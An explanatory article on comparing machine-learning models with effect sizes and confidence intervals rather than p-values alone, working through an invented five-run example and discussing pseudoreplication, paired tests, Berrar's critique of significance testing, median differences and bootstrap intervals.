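# Effect sizes and estimation statistics in comparisons of machine-learning models

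## Two models, ten scores and a significance test

Estimation statistics reports how large an effect is, with an interval for the uncertainty of that figure. The more common approach, the null-hypothesis significance test, computes how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and calls the result significant when the surprise passes a cut-off. Both apply wherever measurements are noisy, including in comparisons of two machine-learning models. To find out which model is better, a researcher trains each model on one set of examples and scores it on examples it has not seen. The same model gets a somewhat different score on each run because training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. The score also depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

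Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, writes that the dominant practice for comparing language models is to report one accuracy per model and declare the higher one better, without testing whether noise could explain the gap. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, criticizes papers that claim an improvement of one or two percentage points from a single run.

Here is an invented example with a gap of about that size. A researcher trains models A and B five times each. The researcher randomly splits the data into a training part and a test part five times. Run 1 of both models uses the first split, run 2 uses the second, and so on. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of test examples the model gets right.

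| Run | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 80.6 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

### Standard deviation and standard error

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically falls from that mean. A's five scores differ from their mean, 81.5, by −0.3, 0.4, −0.7, 0.6 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 1.10. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.275, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.52. (Dividing by five would make the variance too small on average, because the mean comes from the same five scores.) For B, the squares add up to 0.78, the variance is 0.195 and the standard deviation is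 0.44.

The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 0.52/√5 = 0.23 for A and 0.44/√5 = 0.20 for B. Habibzadeh (2025) explains in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data and the standard error reflects the precision of the mean. More runs do not make A's accuracy vary less from run to run, so its standard deviation stays at about half a point, but quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error. The standard deviation is the relevant measure for someone who will train A once and use that copy, and the standard error is relevant for someone who wants to know A's average accuracy.

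Both "81.5 ± 0.5" and "81.5 ± 0.2" are therefore correct summaries of the same five runs, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of more than two. The author checklist in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) requires papers to make clear which of the two an error bar shows.

### What counts as one observation

The standard error depends on n, the number of observations, and n is easy to get wrong. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets travelling through a network, sets n to a million and reports a tiny standard error. If all the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one set of random choices, the student has a million measurements of a single experimental unit. Whatever was peculiar to that run affected every packet in it. Statisticians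 use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting dependent observations as independent.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, shows how badly an analyst can be misled by treating repeated measurements as independent. He takes two simulated rats from a population whose true mean is 50, measures each rat ten times, and tests whether the population mean is 50. If all twenty measurements are treated as independent, p is 0.00000027 and the analyst confidently rejects a true hypothesis. If each rat's measurements are averaged first, p is 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would only make the estimates for those two rats more precise.

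The solution is to choose the unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one independent observation, before computing anything. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, on which the measurement is made. In the example, each run is an experimental unit and each test example is only an observational unit, so n is five per model. If each split had 100,000 test examples, treating A's 500,000 right-or-wrong marks as independent observations would give a standard error of about 0.05 points instead of 0.23.

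A bigger test set removes some noise. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a score into a part that comes from the test items and a part that comes from retraining. More items shrink only the first part. Once that part is small, the precision of the comparison depends only on the number of training runs.

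The unit also depends on the question. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing two finished predictors from comparing two learning algorithms, which would produce a different predictor from each training set. Much evaluation of language models compares finished predictors, for which the test case is a proper unit, but the cases may not be independent. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error for one model, from 0.44 to 1.34. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers a model generates to them as a single unit; for one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated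 the sample more than a hundredfold.

For simplicity, the example assumes that each of the five splits is a fresh draw of data. Researchers more often cut all their splits from one dataset. The training sets then overlap and, as Williams points out, are not independent, so the test needs a correction. Without it, the calculations below would make p too small.

### The unpaired test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same mean accuracy over all the runs the researcher might have made. The unpaired t-test treats the two sets of five scores as unrelated samples:

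1. The difference between the means is 81.5 − 80.6 = 0.9.
2. The pooled variance combines the spread of both models: (1.10 + 0.78)/8 = 0.235. Its square root is 0.485.
3. The standard error of the difference is 0.485 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.307.
4. The test statistic t is the difference divided by its standard error, which comes to 2.94.

The observed gap is about three times its standard error. The researcher converts this ratio, t, into a probability using the t distribution, which describes how t would vary over many repeats of the experiment if the null hypothesis were true. The distribution's shape depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left after estimating the means. Here there are eight, because two means are estimated from ten scores. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a t of 2.94 or more in either direction is about 0.02. Welch's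 version of the test, which does not assume that A and B have equal spread, gives the same t here and almost the same p.

### The paired test

The unpaired test ignores the fact that both models were scored on the same splits. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain what this loses. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. If both sat the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

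A paired t-test therefore uses the five differences in the last column of the table, 1.1, 1.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1. Their mean is again 0.9, their standard deviation is 0.29, and their standard error is 0.29/√5 = 0.13. Dividing the mean by the unrounded standard error gives t = 6.90. The test has 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.002.

Only the denominator has changed. The variance of a difference is the variance of A plus the variance of B minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the example that is 0.275 + 0.195 − 2 × 0.1925 = 0.085. The correlation between the two columns is 0.83. Split 4, for example, was easy for both models, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

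Correlations in real experiments can be even higher. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compares training arms over ten folds (parts of a dataset that take turns as the test set) and reports a correlation of 0.993 in one comparison. The effect was well within the run-to-run scatter, but its interval excluded zero because a paired test compares the effect with the scatter of the differences.

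Runs can also be paired by seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) ran an economic simulation with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Under one training objective, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039 whether or not the analysis paired the runs. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, and the unpaired interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

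Pairing helps only when the correlation is positive, and it reduces power when the correlation is negative. In small experiments it also reduces power at zero correlation, which qualifies Sharma's view that it does no harm there. In the example, pairing cuts the degrees of freedom from eight to four, which raises the t needed for p = 0.05 from 2.31 to 2.78. The researcher should choose the test based on the experiment's design, before seeing either p-value. Here the runs shared their splits, so the paired test is appropriate.

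### What the two p-values mean

The p-value of 0.002 means that if A and B had the same mean accuracy, and if every other assumption of the paired test held, about two in a thousand experiments of this design would give a t of at least 6.90 in either direction. For the unpaired test, under its own assumptions, about two in a hundred would give a t of at least 2.94 in either direction. The other assumptions matter a great deal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests the whole set of assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis for its result, so a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

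The paired t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which matters a good deal with only five runs and can't be checked from them. A sign-flip permutation test assumes only that, under the null hypothesis, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive. It counts how many of the 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs give a mean at least as far from zero as 0.9. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns do, so for the same ten scores this test gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

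The conflict is worse with three runs. On a news-classification task, Du measured a gain of 1.03 points over three seeds, for which Welch's test gave p = 0.003 and the permutation test gave p = 0.24. Three pairs allow only eight patterns of signs, so an exact permutation test can never give a p-value below 0.25. Du's is slightly lower because the patterns were sampled at random. Du welcomes the higher p-value as a guard against over-claiming, but the test would have given much the same p-value for a gain of thirty points.

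People misread p-values in a handful of standard ways. Applied to the paired result, most of them from the list that Greenland and colleagues compiled, they are:

- "There is a 0.2% chance that A and B are equally good." The calculation assumes that they are equally good, so it cannot yield the probability of that.
- "There is a 0.2% chance that luck alone produced the gap." This is the same error in other words.
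- "If we call A better, we have a 5% chance of being wrong." The 5% is how often the procedure raises a false alarm over many uses in which the null hypothesis is true. It does not describe this one use.
- "A repeat would be significant 99.8% of the time." Even if the true difference were exactly the observed one, a repeat would have an even chance of a larger p-value.
- "Had p been above 0.05, A and B would have been shown to perform alike." Such data may simply be too few to tell. Knopov and Shvai complain that claims of equal performance in machine learning often rest on just this, with two or three runs per method.
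- "0.002 is a bigger effect than 0.02." Both came from a gap of 0.9. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reports, rules this reading out.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent people from misreading p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of the best known, from 1986, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a t-test with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it. Three of the statements were each accepted by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. In a later study with the same questions, 80% of research methods teachers got at least one wrong.

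### Confidence interval and effect size

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Greenland and colleagues relate the 95% interval to the significance test by describing it as the range of values that would each give p > 0.05 if tested as the hypothesis. The interval for A's mean accuracy is 81.5 ± 2.78 × 0.23, or 80.85 to 82.15, and B's is 80.05 to 81.15. The 95% describes the method over many experiments, and this particular interval for A either contains the true mean or does not. Only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers got this point fully right in a study that Lytsy and colleagues cite. The difference between A and B is significant even in the unpaired test (p = 0.02), although the two intervals overlap and many readers would conclude from this that it is not. A comparison of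 models should therefore use the interval for the difference itself.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. It can be in the units of the metric, such as the 0.9 percentage points between A and B, or in standardised units, as with Cohen's d, which divides the difference by a standard deviation. In both t-tests, p depends on the spread of the scores and the number of runs as well as the difference, so nobody can recover the 0.9 from p alone. Suppose that B is already in use and that A costs more to run. A team deciding whether to switch would learn from either test that the data fit poorly with there being no difference, but it would still need to know how much better A is.

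## Why a p-value does not say how large a difference is

Berrar (2017), in *Confidence Curves*, argues that researchers should stop using significance tests to compare classifiers (models that sort examples into categories) and should estimate the differences instead. His argument, much of which comes from older disputes in psychology and medicine, has four main premises:

1. A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the precision of its measurement.
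2. With enough data, any difference other than exactly zero becomes significant.
3. Two models hardly ever perform exactly alike, so a researcher learns little by rejecting a difference of zero.
4. The same p-value also fits a second hypothesis, under which the difference is not zero.

Each premise is at least partly right, and the dispute is mostly about how much follows from it.

### Size and precision

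In Berrar's example, one classifier's accuracy differs from a first rival's by 0.15 (15 percentage points), with a standard deviation of 0.10, and from a second rival's by 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.06. These are standard deviations of the estimated difference, which the previous section called standard errors. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives 1.5 and 2. Under the normal distribution, the p-value is 0.134 for the larger difference and 0.046 for the smaller one, so only the smaller difference is significant.

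The 95% interval for the larger gap runs from −0.05 to 0.35. The interval for the smaller gap runs from just above 0 to 0.24, so it lies wholly inside the first. The data don't show that the two gaps differ, because they are 0.03 apart and the standard error of that difference is at least 0.04, however closely the two estimates are correlated.

Very different gaps can also produce the same p-value. Model A beat model B by 0.9 points over five paired runs, with p = 0.002. With 500 paired runs and the same scatter in the differences, a gap of 0.04 points would give the same p-value.

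A large difference can fail to reach significance when the sample is small. Berrar trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on 100 examples with a weak signal, and compared it with a coin toss. The forest made 45 errors and the coin made 55. The difference of ten points was not significant (p = 0.20), and its interval ran from −3.8 to 23.1 points. Berrar takes this as a sign of at least a moderate effect. That reading is generous, because the interval also includes an advantage of nearly four points for the coin. But reporting only "no significant difference" would hide the possibility that the forest is 20 points better.

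*The 2019 ASA Guide to P-values and Statistical Significance* (2019), a commentary on the American Statistical Association's guidance, argues that p-values are not at fault for failing to measure the size of an effect. It calls the point a tautology, because a probability is not an effect size. The commentary asks only that nobody judge the importance of an effect from significance alone. Lew (2013) goes further, arguing that p-values are useful indices of evidence because each one corresponds to a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for every possible size of the effect.

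A reader can sometimes work backwards from a p-value to the size of the difference. Here, the exact p-value of the paired test and the number of pairs, five, give t = 6.9, so the mean difference is about 3.1 times the standard deviation of the differences. A reader who also knows that standard deviation, 0.29, can multiply to recover the difference of 0.9 points. Lew's defence is therefore a good reason not to dismiss p as evidence, but it does not justify leaving out the 0.9, which is much easier to print than to reconstruct.

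### Large samples

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so for a fixed true difference, t tends to rise in proportion to the square root of n. If A's true advantage over B were a hundredth of a percentage point, and the scatter were the same as in the example, we would expect t to reach 1.96, the cut-off in large samples, at about 3,300 pairs of runs. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) notes that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurements are precise enough. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) gives the same warning and advises researchers to measure effect size as well.

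Training 3,300 pairs of models to detect a difference of a hundredth of a point is impractical, but adding test examples takes much less work and can also make a trivial difference significant. Berrar trained a CART decision tree on 10,000 examples and a second tree on the same examples with 100 of the labels swapped, then tested both on another 10,000. In one experiment, the tree trained on the clean labels was 0.43 points better, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.84, which is significant but hardly matters. Over 1,000 repeats, the clean tree was significantly better 171 times and the corrupted tree 139 times. The mean difference was 0.23 points and the median was zero.

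The size of the sample explains only part of this. If the test had been picking up a small real advantage, nearly all the significant results should have favoured the clean tree, but 45% favoured the corrupted one. This is probably because Berrar used McNemar's test, which compares two trained models rather than the methods that produced them. In some experiments the corrupted tree probably did turn out better, so a significant result could be correct about those two trees and still mislead a reader about whether wrong labels do harm. This is a mistake about the unit of analysis, and an interval computed from the same test examples would have the same problem.

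Berrar's best-known illustration has a similar weakness. He compared a random forest with CART on Transfusion, a public dataset, using ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This gave p = 0.065. He then repeated the cross-validation on the same data, dividing it into ten different parts each time. With three rounds p was below 0.05, and with ten it was 0.003.

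The test he used includes a correction for overlapping training sets. Its standard error is s × √(1/(10r) + 1/9), where s is the standard deviation of the differences across folds and r is the number of rounds. The 1/9 is the ratio of test examples to training examples, and it does not shrink as r grows. Going from one round to ten therefore cuts the standard error by about a quarter, whereas an ordinary t-test would cut it by more than two-thirds. The degrees of freedom also rise from 9 to 99. Together, these changes would lower p from 0.065 to about 0.007 even if the mean difference and s stayed the same.

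No new examples entered the dataset. As Berrar says, the differences become more and more dependent because the researcher keeps analysing the same data, which violates the assumptions of the test. Lazic's two rats illustrate the same problem. The repeated analysis shows that a researcher can manufacture significance, but not what happens to p when a sample really grows. It also gives no reason to prefer estimation, because the interval that Berrar recommends uses the same standard error and degrees of freedom as the test, and would also exclude zero after ten rounds.

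Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, studied the problem using classifiers they had built to be equally good. They trained a model on brain scans, then made one copy by adding random numbers to its coefficients and another by subtracting the same numbers. A given set of numbers may harm one copy more than the other, but neither copy has an advantage in advance. On one dataset, increasing the rounds of cross-validation from one to ten raised the share of comparisons with p below 0.05 by 49 percentage points on average. The corrected test gave more conservative p-values, but they still depended on the number of folds and rounds. The team also compared five ordinary classifiers on that dataset, using 100 combinations of test and cross-validation set-up. Almost every pair differed significantly under at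 least one combination, but no pair did under all of them.

With enough data, a test can detect even a very small real difference, but that is an odd reason to criticize a test. A good method ought to detect smaller differences as the data grow, and the mistake is to read "significant" as "important". Researchers whose sample size is the number of training runs also seldom have that much data. With three or five runs per model, they are more likely to make too much of a large gap that came from noise. Even Drummond, who argues against the field's reliance on significance tests in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), allows there that tests may be useful as "a safeguard against over-interpretation of subjectively large effects in small samples".

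### Is the difference ever exactly zero?

A null hypothesis can name any value, but researchers nearly always test zero. In *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994) calls this the "nil hypothesis" and argues that it is always false. He quotes the statistician John Tukey on the effects of any two treatments: "They are always different—for some decimal place". If Cohen is right, researchers with a large enough sample will always reject the nil hypothesis, and they learn nothing new by rejecting it.

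Cohen's main evidence is an unpublished study by Paul Meehl and David Lykken. They took 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, such as birth order, religious preference and whether they liked school, and tested every pair for a relationship. All 105 tests were significant, 96% of them with p below 0.000001. Many of the relationships were also too large to dismiss as trivial. Meehl called this tendency of everything to correlate with everything else the "crud factor".

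Drummond thinks machine learning has its own crud factor. Experimenters could control programs much more tightly than psychologists can control people, but they seldom do. They typically tune their own algorithm with care and run the baseline on its default settings. A difference then appears whether or not the new idea has any merit, so a significant result gives the idea no particular support. This is a good criticism of the experiments, but it applies to estimates too. If half of A's 0.9-point lead came from better tuning, the interval around 0.9 would be centred too high.

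The usual reply to Cohen is that researchers want to know the direction of a difference. *The Earth is Flat* (2019) grants that a difference of exactly zero is implausible, but notes that nobody who compares the heights of men and women reports only that they differ. *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) discusses a similar reading of tests, which Jones and Tukey proposed in 2000. Under this reading, the researcher may say which mean is higher if p is below 0.05, and otherwise the direction remains undetermined.

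Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, formalize this as a choice between declaring the difference positive, declaring it negative and making no decision. Declaring the wrong direction has a loss of 1, declaring the correct one has a loss of 0, and making no decision has a loss of half the significance cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, a wrong direction is therefore 40 times as bad as no decision. The rule with the lowest expected loss is to declare a direction only when the probability of the opposite one is below 0.025, which is very close to an ordinary two-sided test. The derivation does not require that the difference could be exactly zero.

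Even if the nil hypothesis is always false, researchers who reject it can get the direction of the difference wrong. The psychologist Frank Schmidt overlooks this risk in an argument that Cohen takes from him. Schmidt reasons that if the nil hypothesis is always false, nobody can reject it wrongly, so the false-alarm rate is 0% and researchers who correct for multiple tests are guarding against an error that can't occur. The risk of getting the direction wrong is greatest when a test has low power, meaning little chance of detecting the difference. In the simple case that Rice and Krakauer analyse, a test with less than 12% power does worse than ignoring the data and never deciding, because more than 2.5% of its significant results have the wrong sign.

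The reply shows that a test of zero can be informative even when zero is not credible, but not that a test is the only way to get that information. Harris (1997), in *Significance tests have their place*, defends tests as a way to establish direction, but acknowledges that confidence intervals can also establish it, with the same error rates. Drummond's complaint about size also remains valid, because a difference in the right direction may be arbitrarily small.

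Sometimes the true difference could also be exactly zero. Cohen makes exceptions for randomised experiments such as clinical trials, and for laboratory tests of clairvoyance, where any departure from chance would matter. He also says that the nil hypothesis can be true in a computer simulation, though a stray electron might make it false. He meant this as a joke, but machine-learning experiments also run on computers, so the nil hypothesis may sometimes be true of them.

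A null hypothesis can be exactly true, as it is for one of Berrar's own datasets. He generated 1,000 training cases with ten random numbers each and labelled them at random, 20% as one class and 80% as the other, so the numbers carry no information about the label. A random forest reached 79.6% accuracy and CART 78.2%, both below the 80.0% scored by always guessing the more common class. The null hypothesis can also be true when an engineer rewrites code in a way that should leave the results unchanged, or when someone compares two batches of runs that differ only in their seeds. In such cases a test limits how often a researcher announces an effect that does not exist. Berrar accepts tests for feature selection, which picks out useful inputs from a large number of candidates, many of which may well be irrelevant. Hagen (1997), in *In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test*, argues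 that "the null is always false" is not a good reason to give up tests, and he seems to be right, at least for machine learning.

### A second hypothesis with the same p-value

Berrar imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob, who compare a new classifier with an established one. Bob tests the hypothesis that there is no difference, Alice tests the hypothesis that the difference is ten points, and both get p = 0.15. Neither rejects their hypothesis, so the results rule out neither equality nor a large advantage.

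Berrar calls the second hypothesis the "entangled" null hypothesis. In a symmetric test it always lies at twice the observed difference, so Alice and Bob must have observed a difference of five points. The test statistic for a hypothetical difference h between models A and B is (0.9 − h)/0.13. It is 6.9 for h = 0 and −6.9 for h = 1.8, so "A and B are equally good" and "A is 1.8 points better" have the same p-value, 0.002.

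When p is that small, it hardly matters that the data fit both hypotheses equally well, because they fit both badly. It matters more when p is large and someone wants to conclude that two models perform alike. Bob's data fit a ten-point advantage exactly as well as equality, and they fit every value in between better than either.

Berrar adds that there is no reason to prefer either hypothesis, but this is true only if the researcher has nothing but the data to go on. If the new classifier differs from the old one in a single minor setting, a ten-point advantage was much less likely from the start. The problem also largely disappears if Bob reports the observed five points beside his p-value, since anyone can then double it to get the ten-point alternative. Berrar's remedy is the confidence curve, which plots the p-value of every possible difference, so he objects to reporting a single p-value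 for zero, not to p-values in general.

### The stopping plan

Berrar also objects that p depends on what the researcher intended to do. Alice and Bob now test their new classifier on the same six datasets in the same order. It wins on the first five and loses on the last. The null hypothesis is that it has an even chance of winning on each dataset.

Alice had planned to use all six datasets regardless of the results. Under her plan, the one loss could have come anywhere, so there are six ways to get five wins and one way to get six. Each way has probability 1/64, so the one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. Bob had planned to stop at the first loss. Under his plan, the loss could only come last, so there is one way to get this result, with probability 1/64. The probability of a longer winning run is also 1/64, so his p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. Bob's result is significant and Alice's is not,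 although they saw identical results.

Berrar regards the p-value's dependence on when the researcher would have stopped as a potentially serious flaw in its logic. A defender would answer that a p-value describes how often chance would produce such a result, which does depend on the stopping plan. Berrar's second example is less convincing. Alice finds nine wins in ten datasets but had a contingency plan to try ten more, and he calculates that this plan raises her p-value from 0.021 to 0.34. His calculation counts nine or ten wins out of twenty as extreme outcomes, although these are among the most likely results by chance.

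The objection doesn't favor intervals over tests because, as Berrar notes, the researcher's intentions affect confidence intervals too. On the six datasets, the observed share of wins is five in six under either plan, but a one-sided 95% interval for the probability of winning starts at 0.42 under Alice's plan and at 0.55 under Bob's, so only hers includes an even chance. Both need to disclose their plans, whichever method they use.

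### What the premises support

The first premise alone shows that researchers must report the size of a difference, and defenders of tests do not really disagree. Harris, who defends tests, calls intervals a useful addition to them.

A test can still give a team that is thinking of replacing B with A some protection against switching to a model that is actually worse, if the unit of analysis is right. Berrar wants to replace tests altogether. Drummond would encourage intervals in the short term but let experimenters choose any method they can justify. Their case for going beyond reporting the size of the difference has to rest on how researchers use tests in practice, because the mathematics of the p-value does not settle it.

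## Differences in the metric's own units: means, medians and their intervals

The simplest effect size is the raw difference between two models' mean scores, in the metric's units. For A and B it is 0.9 percentage points, so A gets about nine more test examples right per thousand.

### The mean difference

A 95% interval for the mean difference is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom.

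- Paired: 0.9 ± 2.78 × 0.130, or 0.54 to 1.26.
- Unpaired: 0.9 ± 2.31 × 0.307, or 0.19 to 1.61.

Both intervals have the same centre, because the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means. The paired interval is about half as wide, because pairing cuts the standard error by more than half, while the loss of degrees of freedom increases the multiplier applied to the standard error by only a fifth.

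If the team would switch to A only for a gain of at least half a point, the paired interval supports switching, but the unpaired one is inconclusive. The paired interval is the right one here for the same reason that the paired test is.

If the five splits were the folds of one dataset rather than fresh draws of data, the correction for overlapping training sets would raise the paired standard error to 0.29 × √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.196, and the interval would run from 0.36 to 1.44. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that uncorrected 95% intervals from cross-validation on 1,833 datasets were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7 and contained the true value only 55% of the time on average.

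### Three median differences

The median is the middle value when the scores are in order. "Median difference" can mean any of three quantities:

- The difference of the medians. A's middle score is 81.5 and B's is 80.4, so the difference is 1.1. It compares a typical run of A with a typical run of B.
- The median of the paired differences. In order, these are 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. It is A's typical lead when both models face the same split.
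- The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, named after two statisticians who proposed it in 1963. Subtracting every B score from every A score gives 25 differences, from −0.4 to 2.0, and the 13th in order is 0.9. It is the typical gap between a random run of A and a random run of B.

The difference of the medians and the median of the paired differences can have opposite signs. Suppose A scores 80, 81 and 82 on three splits, and B scores 80.1, 81.1 and 80. The difference of the medians is 0.9 in A's favour, but the median of the paired differences is 0.1 in B's favour, because B scores 0.1 higher on two splits and 2 lower on the third. A paper that reports a "median difference" therefore has to specify which one it means. For a paired design, the median of the paired differences is the natural choice.

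An interval for that median requires almost no assumptions. Each paired difference has an even chance of falling above the true median. The true median lies outside the range of the five differences only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has probability 2/32. The range from 0.4 to 1.1 is therefore a 93.75% interval. It is the widest interval this method can give with five runs, so 95% is out of reach for the same reason that the sign-flip test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625.

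The interval for the Hodges–Lehmann estimate comes from the 25 cross-differences. With five runs per model, the range from the third smallest to the third largest has a confidence level of 96.8%, provided that the two models' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift. Here it runs from 0.0 to 1.7, and it is wide because cross-differences ignore the pairing. A paired version of the estimate averages every pair of within-pair differences (including each difference paired with itself) and takes the median of those averages, which is 1.0 here. The difference of the medians has no comparably simple interval, so researchers usually bootstrap one.

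### When a median is better, and what it hides

Suppose that training went wrong in A's third run, and the model scored 50.8 instead of 80.8. A's mean would drop from 81.5 to 75.5, and the mean difference would go from 0.9 to −5.1, with a paired interval from −22.1 to 11.9. All three median differences would stay exactly as they were, because the failed run was already A's worst. (If A's best run had collapsed instead, the difference of the medians would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.8.)

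The better summary depends on what happens to failed runs. The median describes A's ordinary performance well, which is what a team will get if it trains several copies and discards the failures. But a team that trains A once and ships the result may end up with a useless model. The difference in medians would not reflect this risk, because the medians would be the same even if the failed run had scored zero.

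Krishnamachari warns against dropping failed runs without saying so, which hides the failures just as a median can. He advises researchers to write the rule for excluding runs before they start, report how many they excluded, and show the result with and without those runs if the exclusion matters. He also treats the crash rate as a metric in its own right. A paper that reports medians should also report the number of failed runs, for example "one of A's five runs failed".

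Skewed data are the other common reason to use a median. A system's response time is the standard example, since a few very slow responses can dominate the mean. Krishnamachari recommends the median together with the 95th and 99th percentiles, because the slow responses are often the ones users notice.

If the scores are roughly normal, the median is a less precise estimate than the mean. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) compares intervals for the centre of a normal distribution with known spread, based on 31 observations. The interval is 0.70 standard deviations wide using the mean and 0.88 using the median. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is a reasonable compromise because it is nearly as precise as the mean on normal data and is less affected by an occasional failed run.

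### The bootstrap

To see how much an estimate varies, a researcher would ideally repeat the whole experiment many times. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, imitates this by treating the observed runs as if they were the whole population and drawing new samples from them. For the five paired runs, the procedure is:

1. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the mean of the paired differences.
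2. Draw five runs at random from the original five, with replacement, so that some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. Keep A's and B's scores for each run together.
3. Compute the statistic again on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Put the results in order and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

A resample might consist of runs 3, 3, 1, 5 and 4, with a mean difference of 0.78. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples, so a computer can go through them all. The resulting interval for the mean difference is 0.64 to 1.08.

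This interval is much narrower than the t interval of 0.54 to 1.26, but the extra precision is not real. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons. Resampling in effect computes the variance by dividing by n rather than n − 1, which makes the interval too narrow by a factor of 0.89 when n is five. It also ignores the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. The t interval accounts for this by using a multiplier of 2.78 rather than 1.96, so ignoring that uncertainty narrows the interval by another factor of 0.71. Together, the two effects shrink the interval to about 63% of its proper width. Hesterberg remarks that people tend to think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which he considers backward.

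Wang and colleagues calculate that for five normal observations, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only about 84% of the time. They also prove that coverage for n normal observations can't exceed 1 − 2^−(n−1), which is 93.75% for five runs and 75% for three. If every observation falls on the same side of the true mean, so does the mean of every resample, and the interval must miss the true mean. With three runs, the bootstrap interval for either the mean or the median is the range from the lowest value to the highest. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because the problem is too few runs.

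Hesterberg corrects this by taking more extreme percentiles, roughly the 0.1th and 99.9th when n is five. In the example, the interval widens and runs from 0.5 to 1.1. Its upper end still can't exceed 1.1, the largest difference in the data, and Hesterberg acknowledges that coverage remains poor at this sample size. Some software offers a "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentile interval around the estimate and would give 0.72 to 1.16 here. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that the basic bootstrap almost always did worse than the other bootstrap methods it tested.

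The bootstrap has a further problem with medians. With an odd number of runs, the median of a resample is always one of the original values, so the bootstrap distribution consists of a few spikes, while the true sampling distribution is smooth. For the median of the paired differences, the interval is 0.4 to 1.1, the full range of the data. Its coverage is 93.75%, which is better than the bootstrap achieves for the mean, but a 90% interval would have the same ends, so the stated level means little. The interval for the difference of the medians is worse. Resampling whole runs again gives 0.4 to 1.1, but the estimate itself is 1.1, so the interval excludes any true difference larger than the observed one.

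Recommendations on the number of runs vary. Krishnamachari prefers the t interval when there are fewer than about eight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) drew small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm that learns to play Atari games. The bootstrap intervals were good from about ten runs but too narrow with three. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) puts the minimum at 100 runs per algorithm and task for the harder problem of comparing many algorithms with each other over a set of environments. Neither result supports bootstrapping three to five runs.

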